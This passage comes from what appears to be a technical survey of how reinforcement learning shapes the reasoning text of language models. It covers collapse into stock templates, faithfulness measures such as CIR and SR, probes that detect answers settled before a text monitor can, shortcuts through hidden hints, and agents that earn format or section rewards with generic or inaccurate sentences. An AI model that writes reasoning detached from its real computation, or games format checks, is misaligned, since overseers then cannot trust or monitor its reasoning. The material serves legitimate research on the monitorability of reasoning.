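The run with the best success rate had the lowest retrieval accuracy, and the run with the worst success rate had the highest. A model can evidently write reasoning that is easy to match to its question and still fail, or succeed with reasoning that is hard to match. Monitoring how much the reasoning depends on the question is still worthwhile for developers who want readable reasoning, but rewarding success may not preserve that dependence.

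### Collapse with the tags intact

The main *RAGEN-2* runs used the format penalty. Wang and colleagues found runs with nearly perfect format compliance but reasoning that depended little on the question. The matching test excludes the tags, so correct formatting cannot raise the score. A model can therefore satisfy a format check while its reasoning becomes much less dependent on the question.

Neither paper compares runs with and without the penalty, so they don't show whether it slowed that loss, sped it up or made no difference. The penalty was only 0.1 points, compared with a bonus of 10 for solving a Sokoban puzzle. As with any format reward, even a larger penalty would have little effect once nearly every output passes the format check.

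In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues suggested a format penalty as one way to encourage structured reasoning, but their models' reasoning got shorter while such a penalty was applied. Both papers used a single reasoning block without named sections. Requiring a named section for a plan or observation might keep the model attending to the details of a question, or the model might fill that section with stock text too.

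## Reasoning that stops determining the answer

The matching test in *RAGEN-2* shows whether reasoning belongs to its question, but not whether it affects the answer. Yu and colleagues developed two measures of the link between reasoning and answer. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much cutting the reasoning short changes the model's answer. The sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a second model, given the reasoning, reaches the same answer with and without the question.

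### How CIR and SR work

To calculate CIR, an experimenter keeps only the first k tokens of the reasoning, makes the model answer immediately, and records the probability p_k of the answer it originally gave. With all T tokens in place, that probability is p_T. CIR compares the two at every possible cut and takes the average:

CIR = (1/T) · Σ JS(p_k, p_T), summed over k from 1 to T

Here JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. It is 0 bits if they are equal and 1 bit if one is 0 and the other is 1. If a model gives its final answer with probability 0.9 wherever the reasoning is cut, CIR is zero. If the probability is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 for the second, each cut in the first half contributes 0.53 bits and later cuts contribute nothing, so CIR is about 0.27 bits.

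CIR also depends on when the probability changes:

| Where the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.9 | CIR (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| Before the reasoning starts | 0 |
| A tenth of the way through | 0.05 |
| Halfway through | 0.27 |
| Nine tenths of the way through | 0.48 |

A model that solves a problem in its first few lines and then checks the result at length will have a low CIR, even though it needed those first lines. Filler lowers CIR if it comes after the solution and raises it if it comes before.

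To compute SR, a program first deletes the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning. A verifier, GPT-4o-mini, then follows the remaining text to an answer, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise. In output A from the pencil problem, the remaining text would still include "60 − 51 =", so the verifier should get 9 both times. If the reasoning were only "I will plan carefully and then solve the problem", the verifier could not get 9 without the question.

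### Training on 40 tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2-3B, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that a program can grade. They chose tasks on which Qwen2.5-3B already had some success but could still improve. Each task had 20,000 training examples, and the models could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

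The prompt specified reasoning and answer tags, but the paper describes only an answer reward and no format reward. The experiment therefore shows how an answer reward can affect the text inside a template, but not whether a format reward would have made a difference.

For Qwen2.5-3B, CIR fell on nearly half of the tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18 of the 40. The correlations in the table are Spearman rank correlations.

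| Result for Qwen2.5-3B | CIR | SR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks on which the measure fell | 19 | 17 |
| Correlation between its values before and after training | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Correlation between its change and the change in accuracy | 0.17 (not significant) | 0.57 |

Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved. This fits the finding in *Echo Chamber* that reinforcement learning amplifies patterns a model already has. Both measures increased reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. On the others, SR fell 63% of the time. A gain that large requires a low starting accuracy, so the model probably could not do these tasks without working through them.

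The results varied with model size. The 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with low scores on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter model's SR generally rose, although its CIR was still close to zero on some tasks.

The researchers also trained models to answer directly, without any reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended below 0.15, these models were about 5 points more accurate on average than the models that reasoned. Where either measure ended high, the models that reasoned were 18 points more accurate. This comparison is useful because it does not involve cutting any text short.

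#### What the models wrote

One task gives the model a matrix and a list of operations to perform on it. After training with the answer reward, the model restated the operations, such as removing a column and replacing every 8 with a 6, but never wrote out a resulting matrix. Its reasoning on a puzzle from the board game Go was a single sentence: "Black should play a move that maximizes their capturing potential." Like the stock text in template collapse, this sentence would suit almost any Go puzzle.

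On a geometry task, by contrast, Qwen2.5-3B learned to write out slopes and line equations and calculate where the lines met, and both measures rose. The paper's appendix describes the opposite change on the same task. At first, a model explained that it had to find where the altitudes of a triangle intersect. By the end, it wrote only an instruction to use the formula for a triangle with vertices A(x1, y1), B(x2, y2) and C(x3, y3), with no numbers from the question. The appendix also attributes this text to Qwen2.5-3B, but it appears in a section on the other models, so it probably came from Llama 3.2-3B.

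### What a low score can establish

Yu and colleagues take a CIR near zero to mean that the model has effectively chosen its answer before it starts to reason. One objection is that a model rarely has to answer after half a sentence of reasoning, so cutting the reasoning short may itself change the model's behavior. Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that measuring the causal effect of a chain of thought alters that effect.

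This problem casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. An interruption that confuses the model should lower the probability of its original answer, which raises CIR. *CRoS* (2026) describes a related problem in which cutting the text removes information as well as reasoning. A model with little useful information in its reasoning has to guess more, so its answer changes easily wherever the cut falls. In that paper, a model rewarded for high CIR averaged 316 tokens of reasoning, with 31% of its steps informative, compared with 1,890 tokens and 52% under an answer reward. Yu and colleagues had more success with a CIR reward on their puzzles, but a high CIR alone evidently doesn't prove that the reasoning is good.

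A more serious objection is that a model may use reasoning it does not need, so a low score does not show that the model ignored its reasoning. A model that can solve the pencil problem at once will have a CIR near zero, but it might still carry an error in its reasoning into its answer. The results from models that answered directly in Yu and colleagues' comparison have the same limitation, because they show only that the task did not require reasoning.

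Altering the reasoning text, as Zhao and colleagues did in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, is a better test of whether a model uses it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) combined the two approaches. It replaced the whole chain with an ellipsis in one test and inserted a mistake implying the opposite answer in another. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the reasoning blocks of DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B and compared the results with ordinary outputs, 45,000 in all. Its conclusion that the reasoning shapes these models' outputs is compatible with a low CIR.

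An explanation can be accurate even when CIR is low. A model might compute 60 − 51 internally and then write down that calculation. The text would describe the method accurately, but an error in the text would not reliably show up in the answer.

SR also has a different weakness: it depends on the verifier, and a stronger verifier might fill in steps that a weaker one could not. Yu and colleagues repeated the measurement with GPT-4.1-mini and found that its results had a correlation of 0.97 with the original verifier's. That is reassuring, but both are small OpenAI models, so they may fill in the same gaps. The verifier may also reply that it found no answer, and the formula as written would count two such replies as a match, so an empty reasoning block could get the maximum score.

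### Answers that settle early in larger models

Early commitment also occurs in large models. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS (120 billion). They used three methods to try to predict each model's final answer from incomplete reasoning. They trained a probe, a small classifier, on the model's internal activations, cut the reasoning short and forced an answer, as in CIR, and asked another model, the monitor, whether the text so far indicated an answer.

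If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model has probably settled on an answer without writing it down. The researchers measured how differently the two methods' accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed. A value near zero means they rose together. MMLU-Redux mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answer compared with monitor |
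| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS | GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On the hard questions, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning progressed at almost exactly the same rate as its internal state. The contrast is weaker for GPT-OSS, but its figures are also noisier because it writes fewer steps.

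In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux outputs from DeepSeek-R1, the probe was at least 90% confident from the first step to the last. In one, on the meaning of the term "New World Order", the model wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed the same. Such outputs contained fewer than half as many reconsiderations, sudden realisations and changes of course per step as the rest. A written reconsideration from DeepSeek-R1 is therefore some evidence of real uncertainty, but there was no consistent link between the timing of these remarks and shifts in the probe's prediction.

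Larger models depended less on their reasoning for the same questions. The probe could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answer early, but for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on its outputs, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. In these smaller models, forced answers also lagged further behind the probe as the reasoning went on. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar prompt may be the cause. If so, cutting reasoning short makes a small model seem to settle on an answer later than it does, and CIR will tend to be too high.

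Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found a similar pattern in several families of reasoning models. The answer often changed from a passing guess to a stable choice in a single step, well before the reasoning block ended. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. The text before that point could still matter a great deal to the answer.

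*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compared cuts at suspicious late steps with cuts elsewhere in the same outputs, across 56 combinations of model and benchmark. The late steps were mostly padding on tasks with simple answers, but cutting them removed useful work on tasks with heavy computation.

Early confidence can also indicate that a model has taken a shortcut. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on problems with hidden hints, such as a question number that was also the answer. They counted an output as a shortcut if the answer was correct with the hint and wrong without it. The model was typically confident early in these outputs, while its confidence rose more gradually in the others.

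For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics problems with hidden hints, a detector based on this difference had an F1 score of 0.90, where 1 would mean no missed shortcuts and no false alarms. GPT-4o, which saw only the text, scored 0.62. The advantage almost vanished on programming problems with openly stated hints, where both scored 0.63. A model can also be confident early because a question is easy, so the signal is most useful on questions the model should not be able to answer immediately.

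### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

Sometimes the reasoning points to one answer and the model gives another. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision model, to watch videos of everyday activities and choose the next action. With standard GRPO, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 52.3% on questions similar to the training data, but GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning adequately supported the answer in only 57.9% of outputs. In one mismatch, the reasoning suggested moving a ball to a golf tee, but the model chose to hit the ball with a club. The paper does not give this rate for the model before training, so the figure alone cannot show that training caused the mismatches.

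The KL penalty appears to be part of the cause. Without it, consistency rose to 70.0%, and accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 46.7% to 51.3%. Chen and colleagues argue that the penalty constrains the reasoning more than the answer because the reasoning is much longer. In the golf example, the first steps resembled those of the original model even though the answer had changed. When the researchers gave the reasoning and the answer separate penalties and made some other changes to the penalty, consistency reached 76.8%. A penalty that preserves the wording of the reasoning can therefore weaken its connection to the answer if the answer reward changes the answer but not the reasoning.

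*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often reasoning and answer agreed before and after GRPO, with a base reward for both correct answers and format. As judged by GPT-4o-mini, the share of outputs in which they agreed fell from 85.2% to 81.3% on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, and from 82.3% to 79.7% on MMVU, which contains questions about videos. Human experts also found declines, but they checked only 50 outputs per benchmark, and the declines were three outputs on one benchmark and two on the other. The format reward evidently did not prevent a small decline, but its own effect is unknown because there was no run without it.

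Huang and colleagues also examined Video-R1-7B, another model trained with GRPO. On MMVU, 18.4% of its outputs combined correct reasoning with a wrong answer, and 2.5% combined wrong reasoning with a correct answer. The first case is a problem for training because the penalty for the wrong answer also falls on the correct reasoning before it.

A second test gave a different impression. The researchers kept the model's reasoning, shuffled the multiple-choice options and asked for the answer again. On MMVU, the model chose the same option 31.4% of the time before GRPO and 49.8% afterwards. The starting figure could be low even if the model followed its reasoning, because much of the text ended with a phrase such as "the answer is (C)", and a model that follows this faithfully will choose whichever option is now labelled C. The increase suggests that the model came to rely less on the letter.

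### Evidence that training strengthens the link

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, reached a more favourable conclusion about reinforcement learning. They replaced a model's reasoning with random reasoning, and separately added a misleading suggestion to the question. Ideally, the first change would lower accuracy and the second would not. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both trained with reinforcement learning, showed this pattern on five of six datasets. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and a model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs showed it on three. These models differ in more than their use of reinforcement learning, so the comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that reinforcement learning made the difference.

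DeepSeek-R1 writes a reasoning block and then a step-by-step solution, and the researchers replaced each one separately.

| Text replaced | Accuracy on addition (%) | On multiplication (%) | On MATH (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.6 | 99.0 | 96.2 |
| Reasoning block | 99.4 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Solution after the block | 27.8 | 65.2 | 85.8 |

The answer depended on the solution and hardly at all on the reasoning block. But the researchers kept the original solution when they replaced the block, so the test could not detect whether the block had influenced the answer by shaping that solution. The block may therefore still have been useful. The test does show that a model's answer can depend on its written reasoning, but mostly on the part outside the tagged block.

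*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also argues that answer rewards encourage sound reasoning. Yu and colleagues' own results on difficult mathematics are consistent with this. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The accuracy gain was 45 points, so 50 is not a strict threshold.

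The paper's example of improved reasoning contains a serious error. The question asks for the area of the region above y = |x| and below y = 3 − |x|, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. The model instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. A verifier could calculate ½ × 6 × 1.5 without seeing the question, so this reasoning could get full marks for sufficiency. Its CIR could also be high, because neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct.

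## Templates with named sections, and whether each section keeps its job

A plain reasoning block can hold any text, so a model that fills it with stock phrases doesn't break any stated rule. Named sections specify what each part should contain. An observation section should describe the current situation and a prediction section should describe what will happen next, so a reader can check each against the facts.

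### Five layouts for agents that see images

In *VAGEN*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a format reward to impose five layouts on the same model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The model acted over several turns and saw its surroundings as images. It played Sokoban and FrozenLake, searched a simulated home for an object, controlled a simulated robot arm, and wrote code to reproduce a picture. Each correctly formatted turn earned 0.5 points, compared with 10 for completing any of the first four tasks.

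One layout required an empty reasoning block, and another allowed any reasoning. The other three had named sections within the block: an observation of the current state before the reasoning, a prediction of the next state after it, or both. The table shows a similarity score for the picture task and success rates for the other tasks.

| Layout | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Home search | Robot arm | Picture | Overall |
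| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No reasoning | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| Free reasoning | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Observation | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Prediction | 0.41 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| Observation and prediction | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The full layout scored highest overall, but about half of its lead over free reasoning comes from the drawer task, one of the four robot-arm tasks. Free reasoning scored 0.00 on that task, and the full layout scored 0.88. All the scores on the four tasks are multiples of one eighth, so each may come from as few as eight test cases.

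Adding a section did not always help. The model failed every robot-arm test with only an observation section, but scored 0.66 with free reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that a single section can hurt if it suits the task poorly. But the full layout, which also includes an observation section, scored 0.91, so an unlucky training run could be part of the explanation.

These scores measure the agents' actions, and an agent can act well after writing an inaccurate section. A prediction might help because it is right, because it makes the model consider its next move, or just because the extra tokens allow more computation. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by swapping in predictions from other games, as Wang and Zhang did with preplans.

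### What the agents wrote in their sections

The appendix to *VAGEN* includes examples from early and late in training. The agents' responses became shorter and more alike, and their entropy fell steadily, both with and without an additional reward for accurate sections. Some agents learned to earn that reward with generic sentences.

In the home search, an early response described a statue on a table and noted that the floor was smooth. A late one was "I will move forward-right to reach the lamp." Another late one had the same form but named a pot and moved forward-left. In both late responses, the direction matches the side where the simulator had recorded the object. These sentences look like a template but still depend on the scene, so they are closer to compressed reasoning than to template collapse.

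The Sokoban examples are less reassuring. In one late response, the agent predicted that it would "push the box left to the target", but according to the simulator's record, the target was directly above the box. A second response made the same mistake with a push to the right. Two others described the current positions correctly but omitted a direction, for example that the box was below the player as well as to the left.

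The early Sokoban responses also had mistakes. One placed the box both above and below the player. These few examples cannot show whether accuracy rose or fell, and the appendix does not list which reward produced them. But they show that a prediction section can contain a well-formed prediction that contradicts the recorded positions and would still receive the full format reward.

### A section the agent may not act on

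*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested both the accuracy of a named section and its link to the next action. The agents gather evidence about a hidden answer, for example by lifting cups to find an object. Before each action, the agent lists the answers it considers possible on one line, such as "cups 2, 4". Because the simulator has the rules, a program can calculate exactly which answers the evidence still allows and compare them with the agent's list.

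Asking for this line, without training, raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.8 percentage points on average. But the untrained models often ignored what they had written. In turns where the evidence was insufficient and the line still listed several answers, they committed to one answer 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

The researchers then trained the agents with a reward that depends on the action and the evidence but not on the line. If two cups remain possible, lifting one of them earns about 0, and naming one as the answer earns −7.42 even if the guess is correct. The table shows results on unseen games from the training tasks. An answer is premature if the evidence does not yet support it, and a line is exact if it lists all the remaining answers and no others.

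| Model | Premature answers, before (%) | After (%) | Exact lines, before (%) | After (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.2 | 34.7 | 47.8 | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 95.1 | 34.5 | 46.8 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.9 | 43.1 | 48.4 | 45.5 |

Premature answers became much rarer, but the line became more accurate for only one of the three models. On a second benchmark, Pro-Worlds, it became less accurate for all three. The agents' actions did become more consistent with the line. When the line listed several answers and the evidence was insufficient, the trained agents committed to an answer on only 0.1% to 2.2% of turns. Many of their remaining premature answers probably followed a line that had narrowed to one answer too soon.

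Sin and colleagues conclude that the trained agent acts on its own stated belief. That is plausible, but the stated belief and the action could also agree because both follow from the reasoning before them. Editing the stated belief and checking whether the next action changes would distinguish these explanations.

They also trained Qwen3-VL-4B with a reward for the line alone. Accuracy on the unseen games was 24.6%, almost the same as the untrained model's 24.5%, and on a set of robot tasks it fell from 34.0% to 19.7%. So even rewarding a section's content may not make the model use that section.

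### Rewarding the actions that go with a tag

Another approach is to reward actions that fit the tags. The agent in Zhang, Chen and colleagues' *RLVMR* (2025) labels its steps as planning, exploration or reflection, and a rule-based program rewards actions that help solve the task. One such rule could credit an exploration step only if the agent reaches somewhere new. This is a stricter test than counting step markers, because a label alone gets no reward.

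The approach worked well on ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, which simulate household tasks and science experiments. A 7-billion-parameter model completed 83.6% of tasks in the hardest unseen group. Zhang and colleagues also report fewer redundant actions and better recovery from errors, which they regard as signs of better reasoning.

Even with those improvements in behaviour, the text under a tag could still be filler. An agent could write "I will explore carefully" and then open a cupboard it had not tried, which would satisfy the rule about trying somewhere new. *Policy-Conditioned Counterfactual Credit for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning of Long-Horizon Language Agents* argues that most existing rewards for intermediate steps are given for text that looks like reflection or verification, without estimating whether it contributes to success. It proposes estimating that contribution through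 interventions such as deleting a step or substituting another.

### Parallel blocks under three reward schemes

A section can also keep its tags while its function changes. Zheng and colleagues designed their parallel block for exploration. When the model reaches a critical step, it opens the block, writes several lines of reasoning inside separate path tags, and combines them inside a summary tag. The paths are supposed to be independent, but in an ordinary model one path can influence another, so the researchers also built a version in which each path can draw only on its own text and the shared text before it. This restriction guarantees that no path copies another, which checking for tags cannot do.

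After training on worked examples, both versions used the parallel block in 95.6% of their outputs. The researchers then trained the version with isolated paths on harder problems under three reward schemes. The first rewarded only correct answers, and the second rewarded the parallel block directly. The third used the answer reward for eight of every ten steps and gave a small bonus for correct answers that included a block in the other two. The last column averages the four benchmarks.

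| Reward | Outputs with a block (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) | MATH (%) | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 13.6 | 17.7 | 18.3 | 69.7 | 82.6 | 47.1 |
| Parallel block | 80.3 | 17.7 | 15.2 | 59.4 | 81.7 | 43.5 |
| Alternating | 63.0 | 19.0 | 16.3 | 67.5 | 84.5 | 46.8 |

With the answer reward alone, use of the block fell from 95.6% to 13.6%. Rewarding the block directly kept it common but lowered average accuracy by 3.6 points. Alternating the rewards kept the block in most outputs with almost no loss of accuracy, but no overall gain either, although the model used the block more than four times as often as under the answer reward. If the blocks helped much with these problems, such a large difference in use should have shown up in average accuracy.

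The version without isolated paths did better. It was trained first on easy problems with the multiplied reward, then on hard ones with only the answer reward. Its average accuracy was 48.9%, compared with 45.1% for a model trained without parallel blocks, and it used a parallel block in 27.3% of outputs. Skipping the easy problems lowered its accuracy to 46.6%. For the version with isolated paths, training on the easy problems lowered accuracy from 47.1% to 38.5%. Zheng and colleagues suspect that restricting what each path could see led this version to learn superficial patterns from the easy problems.

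### From exploring to checking

Zheng and colleagues divided the position of each block's first token by the length of the whole output. The average rose during training, and they inferred from this that the model had shifted from using the blocks to explore to using them to verify. They argue that a weak model has to explore to find any solution, whereas a stronger one can usually rely on a single line of reasoning. For the stronger model, they say, early exploration mainly adds chances for error, so it solves the problem first and then uses the block to check the answer from several angles. They illustrate the change with one early and one late example.

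The average position could also rise without any block moving. Suppose half of the blocks start 20% of the way through a solution and half start 80% of the way through, for an average of 50%. If the model stops writing three quarters of the early blocks and keeps all the late ones, the average rises to 68%. This is a relevant possibility because the model used the block much less often after training with the answer reward. Tracking the number of outputs with early blocks and with late blocks separately would show whether the model replaced exploration with checking or just stopped exploring.

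The block now serves its original purpose less well, because a reader who expects the alternatives the model considered will instead find several confirmations of a solution it already had. The change is still useful if the summary sometimes overturns a wrong answer, since the block would then serve a new purpose. But if the summary always agrees with the answer above it, the model may have just moved the block to where it does least harm. Counting how often late blocks change the answer would help to settle this.

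A block may help during training even if the model later uses it less. In another run, the researchers alternated the rewards for 200 steps and then rewarded only correct answers. The model then used the block less, but its accuracy on AIME 2025 kept improving and peaked at 25.6%, compared with 19.0% for the alternating scheme in the table. The peak makes the result look better than it is, because it is the best point on a curve and the competition has only 30 problems. Still, the result fits Zheng and colleagues' view of the template as a scaffold that makes the model try more approaches early on. Losing the block is acceptable to a developer who only wants correct answers, but not to one who wants to inspect the alternatives.

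### Functional tags in reasoning written backwards

Named steps can also shape a model's training examples. Developers often have questions and good answers but no reasoning, so they show a model the answer and ask it to write the reasoning. The resulting text tends to justify the answer rather than derive it, and a model trained on it learns to write reasoning that assumes the answer from the start.

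Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, tried to prevent this by having the model first write a skeleton, a list of steps that each have one of eight tags: plan, retrieval, inference, evaluation, summary, backtrack, reflection or branch. A short note describes each step without giving its result, such as "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning with the skeleton as a guide.

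To measure the answer's influence on the writing, they compared how uncertain a model is about the next token with and without the answer in view:

influence = (1/T) · Σ [H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, answer, text so far)]

H is entropy, and T is the number of positions, five of which were sampled per text. A large value means the answer makes the text much easier to predict. A separate measure records how much of a model's uncertainty about the answer disappears once it reads the reasoning. The table also shows the results of training Qwen3-8B on reasoning that a larger model wrote under each instruction.

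| Instruction to the writing model | Influence of the answer (× 100) | Uncertainty about the answer removed (%) | ArenaHard score | AIME 2025 accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connect the question to the answer | 31.5 | 5.8 | 50.8 | 33.3 |
| Do not reveal the answer until the end | 34.7 | 5.6 | 51.5 | 35.0 |
| Follow a skeleton | 22.8 | 4.6 | 56.3 | 40.0 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly increased the answer's influence, though the increase was smaller when Peng and colleagues repeated the measurements with Qwen3-8B. They compare this to telling a person not to think of a white bear, but present the mechanism as a hypothesis. The skeleton reduced the answer's influence and produced better training data. Still, training on any of the three kinds of reasoning made Qwen3-8B much worse at competition mathematics than it had been before, when it scored 70.0% on AIME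 2025. The training questions contained little material of that kind.

Models sometimes omitted tags from the skeletons or leaked results into the notes, so the researchers trained a separate model to write in this format. With that model's examples, Qwen3-8B scored 59.5 on ArenaHard and 44.2% on AIME 2025.

Peng and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the skeleton can reveal about the answer. Each tag is one of eight, so it carries at most log₂(8) = 3 bits, plus whatever leaks through the note. This limit is loose, since four tags could carry 12 bits and identifying one of the 1,000 possible answers to an AIME problem takes only about 10. The proof also covers only the skeleton, and the model can still see the answer when it writes the full reasoning.

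None of these measures tests whether a tagged step performs the function its tag describes. Backtracking is the most doubtful case, because a model that can see the answer has little need to abandon a line of reasoning and may stage both the mistake and its correction. A staged backtrack could still be a useful example for a model that will later have to correct real mistakes, but it would be a poor record of how the model that wrote it reached its text.

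### Templates enforced during decoding

A developer can also enforce a template without any reward. Before the model chooses each token, a program finds which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the rest. This prevents the model from skipping a section or misspelling a tag, although an output that reaches its length limit may lack its closing tags. If this method makes every output in a training run valid, a format reward has no effect.

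Whether strict formats harm reasoning is disputed. One argument that they do is that the program enforcing the format rules out only invalid tokens and does not account for how likely the model is to fit the format after each valid one. Suppose a plan must fit on one line. A model begins 60% of its plans with "First" and 40% with "Find". It stops within one line 90% of the time after "Find", but only 10% of the time after "First", because it usually starts a list. Of the plans that would fit without enforcement, 0.36/(0.36 + 0.06), or 86%, begin with "Find". The program allows both openings, so 60% of the enforced plans begin with "First", and most of those are lists forced into a single line.

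Enforcing the format guarantees it immediately, but can push the model into text it would rarely write. In theory, a format reward with a small KL penalty avoids this problem. Dymetman showed that the ideal result is the original model restricted to outputs that pass the format check, so 86% of the plans would begin with "Find".

The order of the sections matters too. If a template puts the answer first, the model has to commit to it before writing any steps, and the reasoning that follows can only justify it. A drop in accuracy would then come from the template's order, and the same program could just as easily enforce reasoning first.

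Another argument for enforcement is that it need not affect the reasoning. If the rules fix only the outer tags, the program intervenes at only a few tokens and the model can write freely between the tags. Enforcement also lets a checker read correct answers it would otherwise miss, and recovering such answers accounted for much of the improvement in Xin and colleagues' format-only training. A fair comparison would give both conditions the same prompt and the same room to reason, unlike the strict and loose runs by Sanyal and colleagues.

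*VAGEN* provides some relevant evidence, although it imposed its formats through prompts and training rather than during decoding. Wang and colleagues kept the observation and prediction sections but changed what the model had to write in them.

| Format inside the sections | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Robot arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary language | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Named fields with coordinates | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
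| Grid of symbols | 0.49 | 0.49 | Not tested |

Requiring coordinates cut success on Sokoban by more than half but did not reduce it on the robot-arm task. This is probably because the robot-arm prompt already listed the objects' positions, whereas in Sokoban the model had to work them out from an image and did so badly. A strict format can therefore reduce success if it requires information the model cannot reliably supply. Enforcing the format during decoding would make the model fill in every coordinate, but would not ensure that they were correct. It could also restore the tags that models omitted from Peng and colleagues' skeletons, but the notes could still give away the answer.

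## Checks that tie a template to its content

A promise to plan can satisfy a format reward or a program that enforces a template, just as a real plan can. A developer who cares about the difference has to add a content check, which tests what a section contains or does. Some checks compare a section with known facts, and others reward reasoning for its connection to the answer. A developer can also build a system in which later work depends on the section.

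### Passing a summary to the next round

The model in *InftyThink+* ends each round of reasoning with a summary. Its next prompt contains only the question and that summary, so it can't see any earlier reasoning the summary omits. All the rounds in an attempt share one advantage, which depends on the final answer, so a useful first summary can earn credit for a correct answer several rounds later.

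A malformed summary already ends the attempt, so the researchers used no format reward. Training without one works only if the model can usually write valid summaries. If it rarely could, nearly every long attempt would fail and training would have little to reinforce. They therefore started with supervised training. They cut existing chains of thought into segments, had Qwen3-4B-Instruct summarise each one, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate the result.

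A summary that the program can parse may still be poor. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's summaries with ones from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, both before and after reinforcement learning.

| Stage of training | Writer of the summaries | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC 2023 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | The model itself | 29.5 | 27.9 | 71.6 |
| Imitation only | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.4 | 28.8 | 73.8 |
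| After reinforcement learning | The model itself | 50.9 | 35.8 | 85.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.4 | 33.6 | 84.6 |

After imitation, the model's summaries had the right format but were slightly less useful than the outside model's. After reinforcement learning, they were more useful. This is good evidence that an answer reward can improve a section's content when later work depends on it. But the outside model's summaries may have done worse partly because the trained model had adapted to its own style, and a person might still find the outside model's summaries clearer.

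The paper explains the reversal with a formula for the ideal summary S, which minimises

I(S; R | Q) − β · I(S; A | Q)

Here Q is the question, R is the reasoning so far, and A records whether the final answer is correct. I(S; R | Q) measures how much the summary retains of the earlier reasoning, so minimising it favours compression. I(S; A | Q) measures how well the summary predicts whether the answer will be correct, and β sets its weight. An answer reward depends on A directly, but imitation ignores it because Qwen3-4B-Instruct wrote the training summaries without access to the attempt's outcome. The formula is an imperfect definition of a good summary, since "I am lost and will probably fail" predicts A well but would not help the next round.

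The model can also ignore its summary and start again, because the question is still in the prompt. Starting again loses little if the solution fits into one round. In testing, a round could contain about 8,000 tokens. The trained model averaged 6,100 tokens per problem across all rounds on 500 MATH problems and 23,400 on AIME 2024. A filler summary would therefore lose important work on many AIME problems, but would hardly matter on most MATH problems or on the pencil problem.

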